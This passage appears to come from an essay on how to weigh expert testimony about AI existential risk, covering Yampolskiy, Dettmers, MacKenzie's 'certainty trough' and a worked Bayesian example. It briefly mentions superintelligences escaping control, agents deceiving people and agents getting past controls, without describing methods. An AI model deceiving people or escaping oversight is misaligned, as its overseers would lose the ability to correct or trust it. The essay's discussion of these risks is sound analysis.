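Yampolskiy and Dettmers each give less weight to people who have knowledge they lack. Yampolskiy calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts" because building AI and making it safe are different skills. He says someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. Dettmers makes roughly the reverse complaint, that philosophers at Oxford imagined an intelligence free of physical limits.

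The cement example is a good one, but specialists in emergency exits have records of real fires, and nobody has records of superintelligences escaping or failing to escape. Safety researchers can study how today's agents deceive people, which is relevant, but no one has yet had the repeated practice and correction with superintelligence that make a doctor's judgment trustworthy.

Yampolskiy also applies his standard unevenly. He dismisses web developers and psychologists for their lack of formal training in the subject, but defends safety researchers who don't write code, arguing that a person can understand the danger of pandemics without working in a laboratory. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to outsiders such as Cegłowski, whose arguments deserve an answer whatever his job.

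Different experts understand different parts of the question. Chip designers know what resources computation requires, security testers know how agents get past controls, and philosophers can tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the five steps together must rely on other people's estimates for most of them and decide whom to believe.

Rosenberg's participants made that choice differently. They considered how they would change their own estimates of the danger if, by 2030, at least three of five named safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved theirs. For the proponents, this would have been one of the most informative events, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates at all. The most informative event for the skeptics was superforecasters changing their minds.

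The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers behind nuclear missile guidance, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that doubt about a technology is lowest among people who are committed to it and rely on it but don't test it themselves. The title refers to their low point on a graph of uncertainty. People closer to the technology, who produce the knowledge about it, have many doubts because they know how messy the tests were. Outsiders who distrust the institution or prefer a rival technology also have many doubts.

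If this holds for AI, the people who train and test models would worry about controlling them, while managers and developers who build products on those models would feel secure. That is plausible, but no survey has sampled the ordinary software engineers who make up most of this middle group.

The idea also fits some of the best-known figures poorly. Dettmers works close to the technology and is very sure about its limits. Yampolskiy studies its dangers and is even more certain of his own view; Field cites his estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe. MacKenzie was writing about confidence that a machine does what its makers say. With AI, someone can be confident that a system will be powerful but not that anyone can control it, so a single curve may not describe both kinds of confidence.

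### Where a belief came from

Knowing why someone holds a belief can change how strongly their testimony should count as evidence. Suppose you give a claim about AI a 10% chance, and a lab employee tells you it is true. If people in her position would say so 80% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the odds rise by a factor of 80/60, and your estimate should rise to about 13%. Now suppose the speaker is instead an academic who risks ridicule, and that such people would say it 20% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false. The odds then rise by a factor of 4, and your estimate should rise to about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they show why testimony deserves more weight when the speaker risks something by giving it.

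The speaker's motive doesn't make the claim true or false in either case. The lab employee may have joined because she already believed it, and may repeat it because her colleagues do, but she could still be right. Likewise, Cegłowski's remarks about believers resembling a cult don't show that the believers are wrong. Yampolskiy similarly observes that 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician thought so. But mathematicians' opinions of a proof are still useful to a reader who can't follow it.

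A speaker's motives matter less when other people can check what the speaker says. Epoch AI's price data were enough to refute Dettmers's claim that chips peaked around 2018, and nobody had to know his employer or his hopes. The claim that a future AI would seek power is much harder to check, so people rely more on sources they trust.
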